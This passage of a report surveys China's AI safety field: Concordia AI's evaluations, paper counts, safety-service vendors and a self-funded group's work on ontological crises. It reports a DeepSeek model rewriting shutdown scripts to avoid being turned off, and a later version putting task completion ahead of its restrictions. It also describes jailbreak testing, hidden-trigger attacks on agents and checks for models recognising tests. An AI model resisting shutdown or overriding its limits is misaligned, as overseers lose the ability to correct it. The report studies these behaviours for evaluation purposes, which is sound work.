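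Zhou's double role creates a conflict of interest, because his laboratory develops models that the group's standards may cover. An independent group would be freer to criticise both the laboratory and the standards, but people who understand frontier models usually work for organisations that build them. The group's four vice-chairs come from other state bodies, including CAICT and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, so they can check a bias towards Zhou's laboratory, though probably not a bias towards the government's existing concerns.

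### What university groups work on

University researchers in China study many of the same questions as independent groups in the West. Yang Yaodong at Peking University has worked on using weaker models to correct stronger ones, which may be necessary if AI systems become too capable for people to check directly. A group at Tianjin University built OpenEval, a set of tests that includes questions about whether a model seeks power, is aware of itself or would cooperate with other AI systems. Concordia's 2024 report, *The State of AI Safety in China*, describes both projects.

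Other groups look for ways to break models. Researchers at Peking University and the WeChat AI team used hidden triggers to successfully attack AI agents that shop online and use software tools. A Tsinghua group worked with the company RealAI to fool Google's and OpenAI's chatbots with altered images. The Tsinghua group also simulated attacks on systems in which several AI agents work together.

Interpretability research was less common. Researchers at another Peking University laboratory found that they could read a language model's representations of different people's beliefs from its internal activity. Ma Yi at the University of Hong Kong led an attempt to build a model that people could understand mathematically from the start. Concordia found few other examples, partly because it left out research on smaller models, where much interpretability work takes place.

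This range of topics suggests that universities already do part, though not necessarily all, of what independent groups would do. A university can fairly easily accommodate a paper on power-seeking models, but a professor would take a bigger risk by asking whether China should stop training them. A student who wants to spend five years on an unfashionable idea needs a supervisor who agrees.

### How Concordia counts papers

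Concordia AI, which is part of the field it measures, keeps the database behind the best-known counts. For its 2024 report, it collected papers and preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from April 2023 to May 2024. It included a paper if Chinese authors had contributed substantially and the research was on frontier models, mainly large general-purpose models or models for science. Concordia published the averages for 2023 and 2024 itself. The two later figures come from EconoTimes's account of Concordia's July 2026 report.

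| Period | Frontier safety papers a month |
|---|---|
| Seven months from spring to autumn 2023 | 6 on average |
| Six months to May 2024 | Nearly 15 on average |
| June 2025 | About 36 |
| April 2026 | 57 |

The rise from 36 to 57 is an increase of 58 percent in ten months. At that rate, output would grow about 74 percent a year and double roughly every 15 months.

Two single months are weak evidence for such a rate. If five of the April papers had appeared a month later, and five of the May 2025 papers had appeared in June, the counts would be 41 for June 2025 and 52 for April, an increase of only 27 percent. If June 2025 had instead lost five papers and April had gained five, the counts would be 31 and 62, an increase of 100 percent.

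Monthly counts vary by chance even when the underlying rate stays the same. If papers appeared independently and at random, at an average of 36 a month, the count would often be six higher or lower. On that assumption, the two counts are compatible with underlying growth of anything from about 4 percent to 140 percent. The real uncertainty is larger because papers bunch together, as researchers hurry to finish before conference deadlines and one laboratory may post several papers in a week.

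The longer record is more convincing because the averages for 2023 and 2024 each cover at least six months, and the April 2026 count is almost four times the 2024 average. Chance and conference deadlines are unlikely to explain a difference that large. Chinese researchers almost certainly publish more frontier safety papers than they did in early 2024, but these figures don't show whether growth has sped up or slowed since.

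Some of the increase may come from the rule on frontier models. Suppose a laboratory spent 2023 testing whether small image-recognition systems could be fooled, and now does the same with large language models. The database now includes its papers, although the laboratory does no more safety work than before. As more AI research moves to large models, the count will rise even if the amount of safety work stays the same. AI research as a whole has also grown, so the number of safety papers could have risen without safety taking a larger share.

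A second database with a different rule would help separate these causes, but there appears to be none. ChinaTalk and EconoTimes both take their figures for Shanghai AI Laboratory's share of papers from Concordia's data, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

### What counts as a key group

Concordia looked at the last two or three names on each paper, because the senior researchers who guide a project are usually listed last. In 2024 it called a group "key" if at least one of its researchers was among those names on three or more frontier safety papers. The count depends heavily on how strict the test is. Concordia had listed 13 groups in October 2023, then made the test stricter, dropped five groups, merged two at Tsinghua and added four. That left 11, even though Concordia thought more Chinese groups had become interested in safety.

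The rise from 11 key groups in 2024 to 28 in 2026 should therefore be read cautiously. Even if the threshold stayed at three papers, more groups would meet it because the average group published more. The test also favours large laboratories. A professor who supervises 60 papers a year qualifies if only three are on safety, while two people who spend a year on one difficult paper do not qualify.

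Universities hosted 20 of the 28 groups in 2026, or 71 percent. At least three of the 11 groups in 2024 were outside universities: ByteDance's Responsible AI team, Microsoft Research Asia and Shanghai AI Laboratory. The university share was therefore at most 73 percent in 2024, so the number of groups may have grown at similar rates inside and outside universities.

The figures don't measure staff either. Fu, who spent less than a third of his time on safety, could appear in the database alongside someone who worked on it full-time. Twenty-eight groups might contain several hundred full-time researchers or a few dozen professors who mainly study other subjects. Concordia could find out by asking each group how many people spend at least half their time on safety, and who pays them.

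### Quality, unpublished work and people without an affiliation

Counting papers gives a minor variation on an old test the same weight as a major discovery. Concordia tried to allow for this by looking at the researchers' careers. In eight of its 11 groups, at least one senior safety author had received a best-paper award or nomination at a leading conference, or was among the most cited 2 percent of scientists in the field. Concordia concedes that these measures are incomplete and out of date. They also reflect earlier work, which may have had nothing to do with safety. A better check would be for specialists to grade a random sample of the papers without seeing the authors' names.

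The database can't include unpublished work. A company may test a model for dangerous abilities and keep the results private to protect its reputation or to avoid teaching people how to misuse the model. State bodies may do the same for national security. The total amount of safety work is therefore larger than the published amount, but the gap could be small or very large.

Independent researchers are easy to miss in counts of papers for other reasons. They may write blog posts or software instead, and those who use a pseudonym and name no institution are hard to identify as Chinese. The counts also leave out field-building, such as running a reading group that persuades students to enter the field.

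The counts also don't show what the state paid for. Researchers usually name their funders at the end of a paper, so someone could record every grant number in the papers from June 2025 and April 2026. If most authors cite NSFC grants for alignment or safety, the small programmes of 2024 have had a noticeable effect. If they mostly cite general AI grants, professors are using money meant for other work on safety research, which an independent researcher could not do without a host institution.

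## Concordia AI and the companies that sell safety services

Independent groups in China that can't get state grants or foreign donations can try to sell their work. Concordia AI does this alongside its research and conferences. Commercial firms such as RealAI also sell safety work, mostly to developers that need the regulator's approval for a product.

### Concordia's people and money

Brian Tse founded Concordia AI and still runs it. He graduated from the University of Hong Kong, according to the podcast *The State of AI Safety in China*. He was an investment banker at J.P. Morgan before he turned to AI safety, according to *Brian Tse* (2025), a profile from SCAI, a Singapore conference on AI. Concordia was active by February 2022, when one of its research analysts gave a talk on growing interest in AI safety among Chinese researchers and policy advisers.

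The term "social enterprise" describes Concordia's purpose, not its legal registration. Social enterprises usually register as companies, which can take paying clients. The Bush China Foundation's profile *Brian Tse* calls Concordia a startup. Another profile titled *Brian Tse*, from Britain's Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), lists Concordia offices in Beijing and Singapore. The Singapore office could accept foreign money for work outside the mainland without filing with the Chinese police.

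At least eight people wrote for Concordia or represented it in 2026, and the full staff is probably larger. Five, including Tse, wrote a report on a DeepSeek model, and two others wrote most of its newsletter. The eighth, Kwan Yee Ng, is listed as a contributor to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

Less is public about Concordia's income. It offers consulting, and DeepSeek paid it for the 2026 report, but Concordia's public summary of that work doesn't give the fee. The published foreign grants for China-related safety work went to other organisations. ChinaTalk describes China's independent safety organisations in general as "thinly staffed or financially opaque".

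Transluce, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, is much more open about its funding than Concordia. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy* reports that 32 percent of the nonprofit's 2025 revenue came from donations from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees, and 6 percent from those of OpenAI employees. Transluce took nothing directly from the companies. Readers would need a similar breakdown for Concordia to judge how much it depends on the developers it tests.

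### From convening to technical work

Lao Mein complained in 2023 that Concordia did only field-building, and much of its work still fits that description, including its seminars, forums and fellowships. Tse co-edited a book on AI governance for Tongji University Press. Ng manages Concordia's work with the United Nations, the global AI summits and "Track II" dialogues (unofficial talks between experts from different countries), according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Kwan Yee Ng*.

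Concordia also explains China to foreigners. It has published *The State of AI Safety in China* since 2023 and added an interactive website in 2026. In the 2024 podcast, Ng said that after ChatGPT's launch some influential people had claimed that China didn't care about AI risks and was unlikely to act on them. She presented Concordia's report as a way to check this.

By 2025 Concordia was doing technical work as well. In July that year, it and Shanghai AI Laboratory published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, a guide for developers of general-purpose models. It covers seven areas of severe risk:

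- cyberattacks
- biological and chemical harm
- persuasion and manipulation
- uncontrolled AI research by AI systems
- strategic deception
- self-replication
- collusion between AI systems

A developer who follows the framework tests a model against two thresholds, a "yellow line" that gives early warning and a "red line" that marks an intolerable risk. If the model crosses neither, the developer can release it and keep monitoring it. If it crosses a yellow line, the developer should strengthen the safeguards and limit the release. If it crosses a red line, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both. Concordia's technical staff helped with a follow-up report on tests of 18 leading models, which found that none crossed a red line.

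The framework is only guidance, and Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia cannot make companies use it. Some Chinese companies had already signed voluntary safety commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul, but AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported in 2025 that none of them had fulfilled these. The laboratory and Concordia had therefore published a safety framework when those companies had not.

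Later in 2025, Concordia launched its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which regularly tests models from China and abroad, so the 2023 complaint is out of date. However, Lao Mein wanted Chinese researchers to do open-ended work such as interpretability, and Concordia's technical work mostly tests models built by others.

### How Concordia tests a model

The first monitoring report covered 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. It looked at cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control. In *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, Concordia explained that developers' own safety tests follow no common standard and that occasional outside tests don't track changes over time.

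The platform combines standard sets of test questions with adversarial testing, also called red-teaming. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) describes a fuller version of this approach, with harmful manipulation as a fifth area of risk:

1. Testers measure what the model can do, for example whether it can exploit software flaws or solve problems in a biology laboratory.
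2. They measure how safely it behaves, with and without guardrails, the extra protections around the model.
3. They attack its safeguards with adaptive jailbreaks, which are prompts that the attacker keeps changing in response to the model's answers.
4. They check whether the model could have seen the test questions during training. They also read the logs for signs that it recognised a test, refused to show an ability or found a way to cheat.
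5. They compare the results with those of the previous version and of rival models.

In all five areas, the DeepSeek model had weaker dangerous abilities than the best proprietary and open-weight (publicly downloadable) models. It could help a user find and exploit software flaws, but it couldn't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It beat human baselines on some biology tests.

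However, jailbreaks cut the model's safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the area. Guardrails improved its resistance by 18 to 47 points, but people who download the model can run it without them. Concordia concludes that a less capable model isn't necessarily safer to release.

In tests for loss of control, the model without guardrails rewrote shutdown scripts in 40 percent of the relevant cases to avoid being turned off. With guardrails, it did so in 12 percent. Concordia advises caution about these results because the model often recognised that it was in such a test. A model that suspects a test may behave better than usual, or may treat the shutdown as part of a story, so the true rate could be higher or lower.

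Concordia's industry-wide results for 2026 seem at first to conflict. In May it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stalled. It launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July, and in August *AI Safety in China* reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

Both results could be right if models' abilities grew faster than their safeguards. Suppose an index multiplied the share of dangerous tasks a model can do by the share of dangerous requests it fails to refuse. If the first share rose from 20 to 60 percent while the second fell from 50 to 40 percent, the index would more than double, from 0.10 to 0.24, even though the safeguards had improved. The change of version could also have affected the numbers. The August rise is good evidence of a trend only if Concordia rescored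 older models with the new method.

### Can a paid test be independent?

Concordia says that it designed, ran and interpreted the DeepSeek tests itself, and that DeepSeek did not review, revise or veto the findings. The two sides agreed the payment in advance, and it did not depend on the outcome. Concordia also points out that in 2026 the European AI Office chose it as one of 20 organisations for a workshop on the qualifications and independence of outside evaluators, though the invitation is a sign of its experience and does not prove its independence.

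The terms protect this report from interference, but Concordia still has an interest in being hired again, whether by DeepSeek or by another developer that reads the report to judge how it would fare. Concordia nevertheless published the shutdown result and the poor resistance to jailbreaks, though neither is good publicity for a client. DeepSeek also deserves some credit for accepting the terms. According to AI Frontiers, it had been absent from the safety commitments that CAICT, the government think tank, updated in July 2025.

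Concordia tested the model through an online interface, without access to its internal workings. Such tests can't measure how easily someone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it to remove its refusals. The report also came late. If "0813" in the model's name means 13 August, Concordia published its findings 15 weeks later, too late to affect the decision to release the model.

### What the commercial firms sell

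At the cheap end of the market, vendors prepare the documents that companies file with the regulator. A ChinaTalk writer posed as a student startup from Peking University and contacted sellers on Taobao, China's largest online marketplace. The sellers quoted 15,000 to 80,000 yuan (about $2,000 to $11,000) to prepare a filing for a generative AI product. The filing needs a safety assessment of more than 100 pages and a list of at least 10,000 blocked terms. One vendor promised to finish the documents in 15 working days, expected the regulator to take about four months, and offered a full refund if the application failed. The startup would still have to make any changes to its model.

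The fee can be a good investment, because many local governments offer subsidies or computing vouchers only to companies that have completed a filing. But these schemes often have other conditions, and a small company can't count on the money.

Larger firms offer more than paperwork. The table lists those for which ChinaTalk or Concordia gives some detail.

| Seller | Services | Known client or partner |
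|---|---|---|
| Taobao vendors | Documents for the regulator | None named |
| BotSmart | Filing help and tests of "ideological alignment", in which its own model grades other models | None named |
| RealAI | Filing help, adversarial testing, content filtering and monitoring after release | SenseTime, through a cooperation agreement |
| NetEase | Safety services that include tests for dangerous abilities before release | Zhipu AI |
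| Concordia AI | Consulting and evaluations of severe risks | DeepSeek |

Baidu and ByteDance also sell safety services, often as extensions of their older cybersecurity products. Both build their own models, so some of their potential customers are also competitors.

Another company, Fangcun AI, published an assessment of DeepSeek's version 4.1 in late 2026. *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*, an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that the model was much safer than earlier DeepSeek models but sometimes put finishing a task ahead of the restrictions on it. Fangcun's chief executive, Li Xiaojian, said the problems were not specific to DeepSeek. Li, whose company would benefit, also argued that a growing industry needs more outside evaluators.

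These prices make BotSmart's estimate of an 89-billion-yuan safety market in 2024 look even less plausible. ChinaTalk counts more than 6,000 filings in total. At 80,000 yuan each, 6,000 filings would have cost 480 million yuan, about half of 1 percent of BotSmart's figure for a single year, so BotSmart must be counting a great deal besides filings. BotSmart's forecast is also inconsistent, because it gives a growth rate of 22.3 percent a year, but growing from 89 billion yuan to the predicted 242 billion by 2028 would take about 28 percent.

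### What customers will and won't pay for

The regulator's focus on political and social content limits demand for other tests. ChinaTalk notes that leading Chinese models have done badly on tests of frontier risks with little reaction from officials. So a company that ignores those risks has little to fear from the regulator. Companies building on an open-weight model that has already passed review may not need much help with content either.

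Yet Zhipu used NetEase to test for dangerous abilities, and DeepSeek paid Concordia to look for loss of control, so there is some demand for frontier safety work beyond what the regulator asks for. A developer might want such tests to reassure foreign customers, to prepare for stricter rules, or because its own staff are worried.

These developers bought information about particular models. They have much less reason to pay for research that would help their competitors just as much, such as a better general method for detecting deception, and even less reason to pay someone to study whether developers should slow down. Customers also usually want answers within weeks or months, which rules out projects that may produce nothing for five years.

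A company can use its profits to pay for research that customers won't buy. RealAI publishes papers on AI safety, and ChinaTalk considers many of them high quality. But RealAI wouldn't tell ChinaTalk how many customers it had, and it has other lines of business, so outsiders can't know whether safety services pay for the research.

Fees from filings alone would be a weak source of funding for safety research. Lao Mein estimates that a graduate researcher costs $30,000 a year, or about 214,000 yuan. A vendor that kept a quarter of each fee as profit would need about 11 filings a year at the highest price, or 57 at the lowest, to cover that. A vendor that could sell 57 filings a year would probably hire another person to write them instead of a researcher.

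AI agents could increase demand for deeper tests. ChinaTalk expects the regulator to make companies liable for what their agents do, just as it made platforms liable for what users post. A list of blocked words helps little when a system can make payments or operate other software, so companies would need testers who look for unexpected behaviour. If that happens, firms such as RealAI could grow quickly and hire safety researchers, but clients would choose the questions those researchers work on.

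### Official partners and what Concordia can say

Concordia also depends on access. Tse advises the World AI Conference on governance, sits on the safety committee of China's AI Industry Alliance, and provides AI expertise to a think tank run by the China Association for Science and Technology. These positions help explain how a small organisation could write a framework with a state-backed laboratory and bring the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, to its forum in July 2026. Concordia could lose much of this access if it embarrassed its partners.

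Concordia AI does criticise official work in its newsletter. In the July 2025 issue, it wrote that CAICT's website on companies' safety commitments gave only generic information about what the companies did in practice, that the updated commitments didn't define the frontier risks they were meant to prevent, and that nobody had said which government bodies would carry out the conference's action plan on AI governance. These criticisms are useful, but they concern vagueness and weak follow-through, which officials can tolerate more easily than an attack on their aims.

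The same issue shows the conflict of interest. Concordia told readers that Shanghai AI Laboratory was "actively working" to put its director's safety principle into practice, and one of its examples was the framework that Concordia had helped write. Concordia disclosed its role, so readers could take it into account. It also has overlapping roles at the World AI Conference, where it is an adviser, a host and a reporter.

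There appears to be no public case of Concordia dropping a subject because of a client or an official, but such a case would be hard to find because an organisation that avoids a subject from the start leaves no evidence. A better test would be whether Concordia publishes a harsh evaluation of Shanghai AI Laboratory's InternLM models.

### Relying on Concordia as a source

English-language readers depend on Concordia for information about the market for safety services, as well as for counts of papers and research groups. ChinaTalk recommends Concordia's 2025 report as the best overview of that market, although Concordia sells such services itself. Very few people produce this work. Eight of the posts in Concordia's newsletter between late May and the end of October 2026 are listed with an author on its front page, and Gabriel Wagner wrote or co-wrote all eight.

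Concordia wants foreigners to see that China takes AI risks seriously, and its access depends on good relations with officials, so it may make the field look stronger than it is. But it also needs income, which gives it a reason to stress how little money there is. Its statements about government policy are the easiest to trust, because readers of Chinese can compare them with the official documents.

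Other English-language experts have some ties to Concordia. The Carnegie Endowment and the Oxford China Policy Lab co-hosted a workshop with it in Shanghai in July 2025. Ng and Carnegie's Scott Singer, one of the three people who studied CnAISDA, both contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. People who work on the same narrow subject naturally meet, but when they agree in print, they may be drawing on the same conversations.

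SemiAnalysis provides a more independent check because it did its own review of the safety results that Chinese developers publish. Concordia's test scores need a similar check, which another laboratory could provide by running the shutdown and jailbreak tests on the same DeepSeek model and comparing the scores.

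## Small technical groups and what they have to work with

Little is on record about technical alignment groups in China outside companies, universities and state institutes. The best-documented group is one Lao Mein mentioned in 2023, whose founder reportedly paid for everything himself and couldn't work out how to get Western nonprofit funding.

### The self-funded group

A reader of *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community* asked what the group was called and was told that it was CSAGI, founded by Zhu Xiaohu, and that its website had been dead for a while. Someone from the group then replied that it used mathematical logic to do fundamental research on "the ontological crisis problem", and that progress was slow because of "our lacking of funding and restricted intellectual resources".

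That reply comes from Zhu's own LessWrong account. In his Future of Life Institute profile, *Xiaohu Zhu*, which lists him under the Center for Safe AGI, he describes working on the same problem with the same branch of logic. The identification is therefore secure.

Zhu confirmed that the group lacked funding, but not that he paid for it himself. He may have had the money to do so. A biography from his 2021 fellowship at the Foresight Institute, an American nonprofit that supports research on new technologies, calls him the founder of University AI, which trains individuals and large companies in China. He had a master's degree from Nanjing University, had studied AI safety since 2016 and was building a research team.

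*Xiaohu Zhu*, an entry in the online staff directory The Org, dates the centre to November 2019 and lists a research post for Zhu at Nanjing University. Such directories are often wrong or out of date. If Zhu did hold the post while he ran the centre, he had a salary and access to a library, and was less isolated than Lao Mein's description suggests.

The fellowship also shows that at least one Western nonprofit knew Zhu two years before Lao Mein wrote about him, but such contacts evidently weren't enough to get him funding for a team.

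### When a goal loses its meaning

An ontology, in this sense, is an agent's model of what exists and how it behaves. An ontological crisis occurs when the agent replaces that model and its goal no longer makes sense in the new one. *Ontological Crisis*, an entry in LessWrong's glossary, gives the human example of a believer who loses faith in God and has to rebuild the aims that depended on that faith.

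*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) introduced this problem for machines. Many theoretical agents choose actions using a utility function, which gives every possible state of the world a number for how desirable it is. If the function is defined over the states in the agent's old model, it may be undefined in the new one, and the agent can't plan until it resolves this. De Blanc argued that such agents need a well-defined procedure for resolving the problem, and tried several approaches on concrete examples.

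One possible procedure is to match states by how they behave. Computer scientists call an exact match a bisimulation. Two states match if every action leads from them to states that also match. The commenter who named CSAGI said Zhu had mentioned bisimulation as part of his approach.

Suppose a delivery robot has a map of a building with two rooms, Left and Right. The command "go left" always takes it to Left, and "go right" always takes it to Right. Its utility is 0 in Left and 1 in Right. It then gets a better map with three rooms in a row: A, B and C. Each command moves it one room, or leaves it in place if there is no room further that way. No room on the new map is called Right, so the robot's utility function no longer tells it which room to prefer.

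To recover the goal, let *a*, *b* and *c* be the degree, from 0 to 1, to which each new room counts as Right. In the old model, "go left" should always end at 0. From A, B and C it now ends in A, A and B. "Go right" should always end at 1, and now ends in B, C and C. Squaring each mismatch and adding them up gives

2*a*² + *b*² + (1 − *b*)² + 2(1 − *c*)²

This is smallest when *a* = 0, *b* = ½ and *c* = 1, so the robot's new utilities are 0 for A, ½ for B and 1 for C, and it can plan again. The total mismatch is still ½, so no exact match exists and the robot is using an approximation.

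The approximation may not be what the designers wanted. If the customer is waiting in B, the robot will drive past her to C. Matching states by behaviour preserves the structure of the old model, but that model never included why someone valued Right. The method also fails when two states behave alike but differ in value. For example, a patient may lie still whatever a medical robot does, whether or not the patient is in pain.

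Model theory, the branch of logic that Zhu chose, studies how formal theories relate to the structures that satisfy them. A theory is a set of sentences, and a structure is a collection of objects and relations in which those sentences are true or false. Model theorists can ask whether a new theory's language can define the terms of an old theory so that the old theorems remain true. Physicists can define temperature through the motion of molecules, so an agent that learns about molecules can still aim to keep a room at 20 degrees. They have no such definition for the soul, so an agent that aimed to save souls couldn't restate its goal in terms of molecules.

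This might help when approximate matching hides the problem. A proof that a translation exists would let the agent continue, while a proof that none exists, or that several exist and give different goals, would be a reason for it to stop and ask its designers. Zhu's plan includes finding the largest and smallest ontologies suitable for a task. For the robot, the smallest would presumably have two rooms, since the robot couldn't tell success from failure with only one.

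The main difficulty is applying any of this to current systems. A logician needs a theory written out as sentences, but a language model stores what it has learned in billions of numbers. Someone would first have to extract the theory from those numbers, which interpretability researchers can so far do only for fragments.

### What the group has produced

In 2023 Zhu promised to share the work when it was ready, but little of it appears to be public. The Future of Life Institute profile mentions "completeness and incompleteness results" without giving the theorems. In *Ontological anti-crisis and AI safety*, an undated talk for Foresight, Zhu proposed designing an agent's ontology from the start to cope with change. He also suggested that a machine's ontological crisis is probably easier to fix than a person's.

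The group's most detailed public work is *AI Safety Through Operational Physics*, an undated post that CSAGI supported and Zhu linked to from his LessWrong account. Instead of model theory, it uses linear logic, in which a premise is used up once someone reasons from it. The proposed agent has limited computing, information and time, and must use some of these resources to criticise each action before taking it. The hope is that such limits keep an agent safe even if nobody can specify its values correctly.

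The post's first safety theorem is that an agent with finite resources can do only a limited amount of harm. The proof assumes that the harm from an action is at most *f*(*r*), where *r* is the resources used and *f* is a function that rises with *r*. It then treats the total harm as at most *f* of the total resources, but this step fails for some rising functions. If *f* is the square root, two actions that use 1 unit of resources each can do harm of 2 in total, but the supposed limit is √2, or about 1.41.

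An extra assumption about *f* would repair the proof, but the theorem would still offer little protection, because a small budget doesn't guarantee small harm. For example, one short command can cut the power to a hospital.

The experimental results need checking too. On a 10-by-10 grid, agents with the budget and the compulsory criticism broke safety rules 0.03 percent of the time, against 12.7 percent for agents with no limits and 8.1 percent for agents with simple caps on resources. The abstract claims a twelvefold reduction compared with unlimited agents, but these figures imply one of more than 400-fold. Neither number is reliable until someone explains the difference or repeats the experiment.

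On LessWrong, *AI Safety Through Operational Physics* appears under a notice of the site's rule against work that language models wrote or heavily helped to write. The notice includes no reasons specific to the post, so it doesn't prove how the post was written.

CSAGI is about seven years old if the directory's date is right, and there appears to be no public paper with its full results on ontological crises. A lack of steady money might well explain this even if the idea is good, but a funder deciding today would have very little to judge the idea by.

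### Supervision, colleagues and English

Zhu didn't say what he meant by "restricted intellectual resources". Small groups often lack supervision, for example, and beginners need someone to tell them which problems are worth a year of their time. In Shanghai, students can get this at a state-backed laboratory. Xinhua Silk Road's *"AI-45° Law" balances safety, performance for sustainable global AI development* (2025) describes students from Fudan, Shanghai Jiao Tong and Tongji universities using automated tools to attack language models at Shanghai AI Laboratory. In one prompt, they ask about the geography of the nonexistent "Azkaban Desert" in central Africa, presumably to see whether the model will invent an answer.

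MERICS, a German think tank that studies China, writes in its profile *Shanghai AI Lab driving both AI safety and development* that state-backed laboratories attract world-class researchers and "can count on excellent resources and infrastructure". An independent group would have to compete with these laboratories for students.

They also have more people. The risk report *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists 21 authors, all from Shanghai AI Laboratory. Three people couldn't cover so many kinds of risk, but a theoretical paper seldom needs more than two or three authors.

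Theorists may have more trouble finding others who share their interest. *Does China have AI alignment resources/institutions*, an older thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that many Chinese safety researchers preferred robustness and interpretability to questions such as how to specify a goal. Ontological crises belong to the second kind. In 2023, Lao Mein thought that recently laid-off researchers were eager to get in early on the next big thing, but he didn't say how many of them knew logic.

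Much of the relevant literature is in English, and translators have made part of it available in Chinese. Concordia AI translated alignment papers to advertise a lecture series whose speakers included Paul Christiano and Rohin Shah, two well-known Western researchers. Zhu translated several books on AI safety, a newsletter on alignment research, and posts from DeepMind and OpenAI. His translations helped other Chinese readers but took time he could have spent on his own research.

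Language models have made it much easier to read in a second language, but publishing in one is more complicated. A researcher who drafts in Chinese and asks a model for an English version may break LessWrong's rule on heavily AI-assisted work, even if all the ideas are the researcher's own. Leading machine learning conferences review papers without the authors' names, so an unknown group has a fair chance there. But reviewers usually expect experiments, which cost more than theory.

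### Models and hardware

Foreign models were hard to use from China in 2023. Commenters under Lao Mein's April post reported that OpenAI rejected accounts with mainland or Hong Kong phone numbers, and that the ChatGPT website didn't load on a mainland connection. People who wanted access got an American phone number or used clone websites, which kept appearing and disappearing. Nobody in the discussion knew OpenAI's reason. One commenter pointed out that American export controls applied to chips and chipmaking equipment, not to online services like ChatGPT.

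These are users' reports from one spring, and companies change their terms. But a clone site is a poor research tool at any time, because the researcher can't be sure which model the site is using or whether its owner has changed the prompt, and nobody can repeat the test after the site closes.

Open-weight models avoid these problems. A researcher who downloads one has a fixed copy to test as often as necessary. The researcher can also read the model's internal activity, change it and see what happens, or retrain the model to find out how easily its refusals disappear. Ordinary paying customers of a closed model can't read or change its internal activity. Chinese developers release strong open-weight models, so a group in Beijing can study important systems without a foreign company's permission.

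A small group may still miss problems that appear first in the best closed models, but this matters little for many questions. For example, Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, found early signs of evaluation awareness in Chinese models, and three people could spend years studying that finding.

The hardware a small group needs depends mostly on the size of the model it studies. Developers commonly store each parameter (one of the numbers a model learns) in two bytes. A model with 7 billion parameters therefore takes up 14 gigabytes, which fits on one good graphics card. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 2,000 gigabytes, which is the memory of 25 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes each. Storing each parameter in half a byte reduces this to seven chips, but the compression may change the behaviour under study. Running a model takes some extra memory, and fully retraining it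 takes several times more.

### A budget for three people

In *AI Safety in China*, Lao Mein guessed that a competent graduate would cost $30,000 or more a year, or $90,000 for three. He guessed that star researchers would cost half to all of what they would earn in the United States, perhaps a few million dollars. There appears to be no more recent public figure for pay at independent groups in China. If graduate pay had grown by 5 percent a year since his guess, three graduates would now cost about $104,000.

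The table uses his $30,000 and adds the other costs. The assumed costs are 30 percent on top of salaries, which the employer pays for insurance and housing funds, $18,000 a year for an office, travel and laptops, and $2 an hour for each rented data-centre chip. These are round numbers for illustration, and chips in China may cost more or less. The second column has two chips running all year, and the third has eight.

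| Yearly cost | Theory | Experiments on small models | Larger experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $90,000 | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| Insurance and housing funds | $27,000 | $27,000 | $27,000 |
| Office, travel and laptops | $18,000 | $18,000 | $18,000 |
| Rented chips | – | $35,000 | $140,000 |
| **Total** | **$135,000** | **$170,000** | **$275,000** |

The 2 million yuan ($280,000) would have paid three salaries for about three years. It now lasts just over two years if the group does theory, 20 months if it runs small experiments and one year if it runs larger ones. A 500,000-yuan state grant, if the group could get one, would cover about six months of theory.

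A group could do serious work on very large models with a modest budget if it prepared its experiments on small models and rented the chips for the large one for only a few days. At $2 per chip per hour, 25 chips cost $50 an hour, so 100 hours on a trillion-parameter model would cost $5,000. Keeping the same chips all year would cost $438,000.

Pay affects most groups' budgets more than hardware does. If all three were top graduates paid $100,000 each, another of Lao Mein's guesses, every budget would rise by $273,000, bringing the theory budget to $408,000 a year. Doubling the price of chips would add $140,000 to the largest budget and nothing to the theory budget.

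The table also suggests why a founder can't pay for a team for long. If the founder takes no salary and hires two graduates to do theory, the group still costs $96,000 a year, more than three times what one such graduate would earn. Most founders without a backer would probably end up working alone, which is far cheaper.

### Other groups and individuals in 2025 and 2026

Few other examples are visible from outside, and some are less independent than they look. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for frontier risks, lists seven of its 21 researchers as affiliated with Long-term AI, apparently the centre run by Zeng Yi. All seven also belong to at least one state-linked body, such as the Chinese Academy of Sciences or the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. These bodies may well provide their salaries and computers.

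Concordia AI remains the clearest example of an independent group, and its technical teams are small. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) has eight authors, five from Concordia and three from Z.AI, a developer that grew out of research at Tsinghua University. The partnership gives Concordia contact with engineers who build open-weight models, which a group like CSAGI would struggle to get. It also means a developer helped write guidance on the risks of its own kind of product.

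Some individuals work without any institution. *What a Beijing Screenwriter and Several AIs Found While Studying AI Safety* is an essay that Ai Chen wrote in Chinese and had Anthropic's Claude translate for the Effective Altruism Forum. It questions the assumption in Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics that robots are subordinate to their makers. It also compares the makers of AI to James Watt, who in Ai Chen's view discovered rather than invented the power of steam. Such work needs almost no money, but it involves no testing.

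There may be more small groups than these. A three-person group that publishes only in Chinese, or under the name of a university where one member teaches, would be very hard to find from abroad.

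## The effective altruism network in China since the 2010s

Effective altruists have organised openly in Hong Kong since 2015. On the mainland they have been quieter, teaching small groups of students, running invitation-only forums and training people to understand both China and the movement's priorities. People who know the network disagree about whether this caution protected AI safety in China or held it back.

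### Groups in Hong Kong and on the mainland

*State of the East and Southeast Asian EAcosystem* (Cuevas, jiayang and colleagues, 2023) listed effective altruism projects across the region in November 2023, leaving out some that preferred not to be public. The only mainland project it named was the China Global Priorities Group, which held discussions, looked for gaps in talent and planned programmes for people working on global problems that involve China. In 2023 the group ran six weeks of discussions on AI and China. *China x AI Reference List* (Siddiqui, 2024) is a reading list based on the texts the group used.

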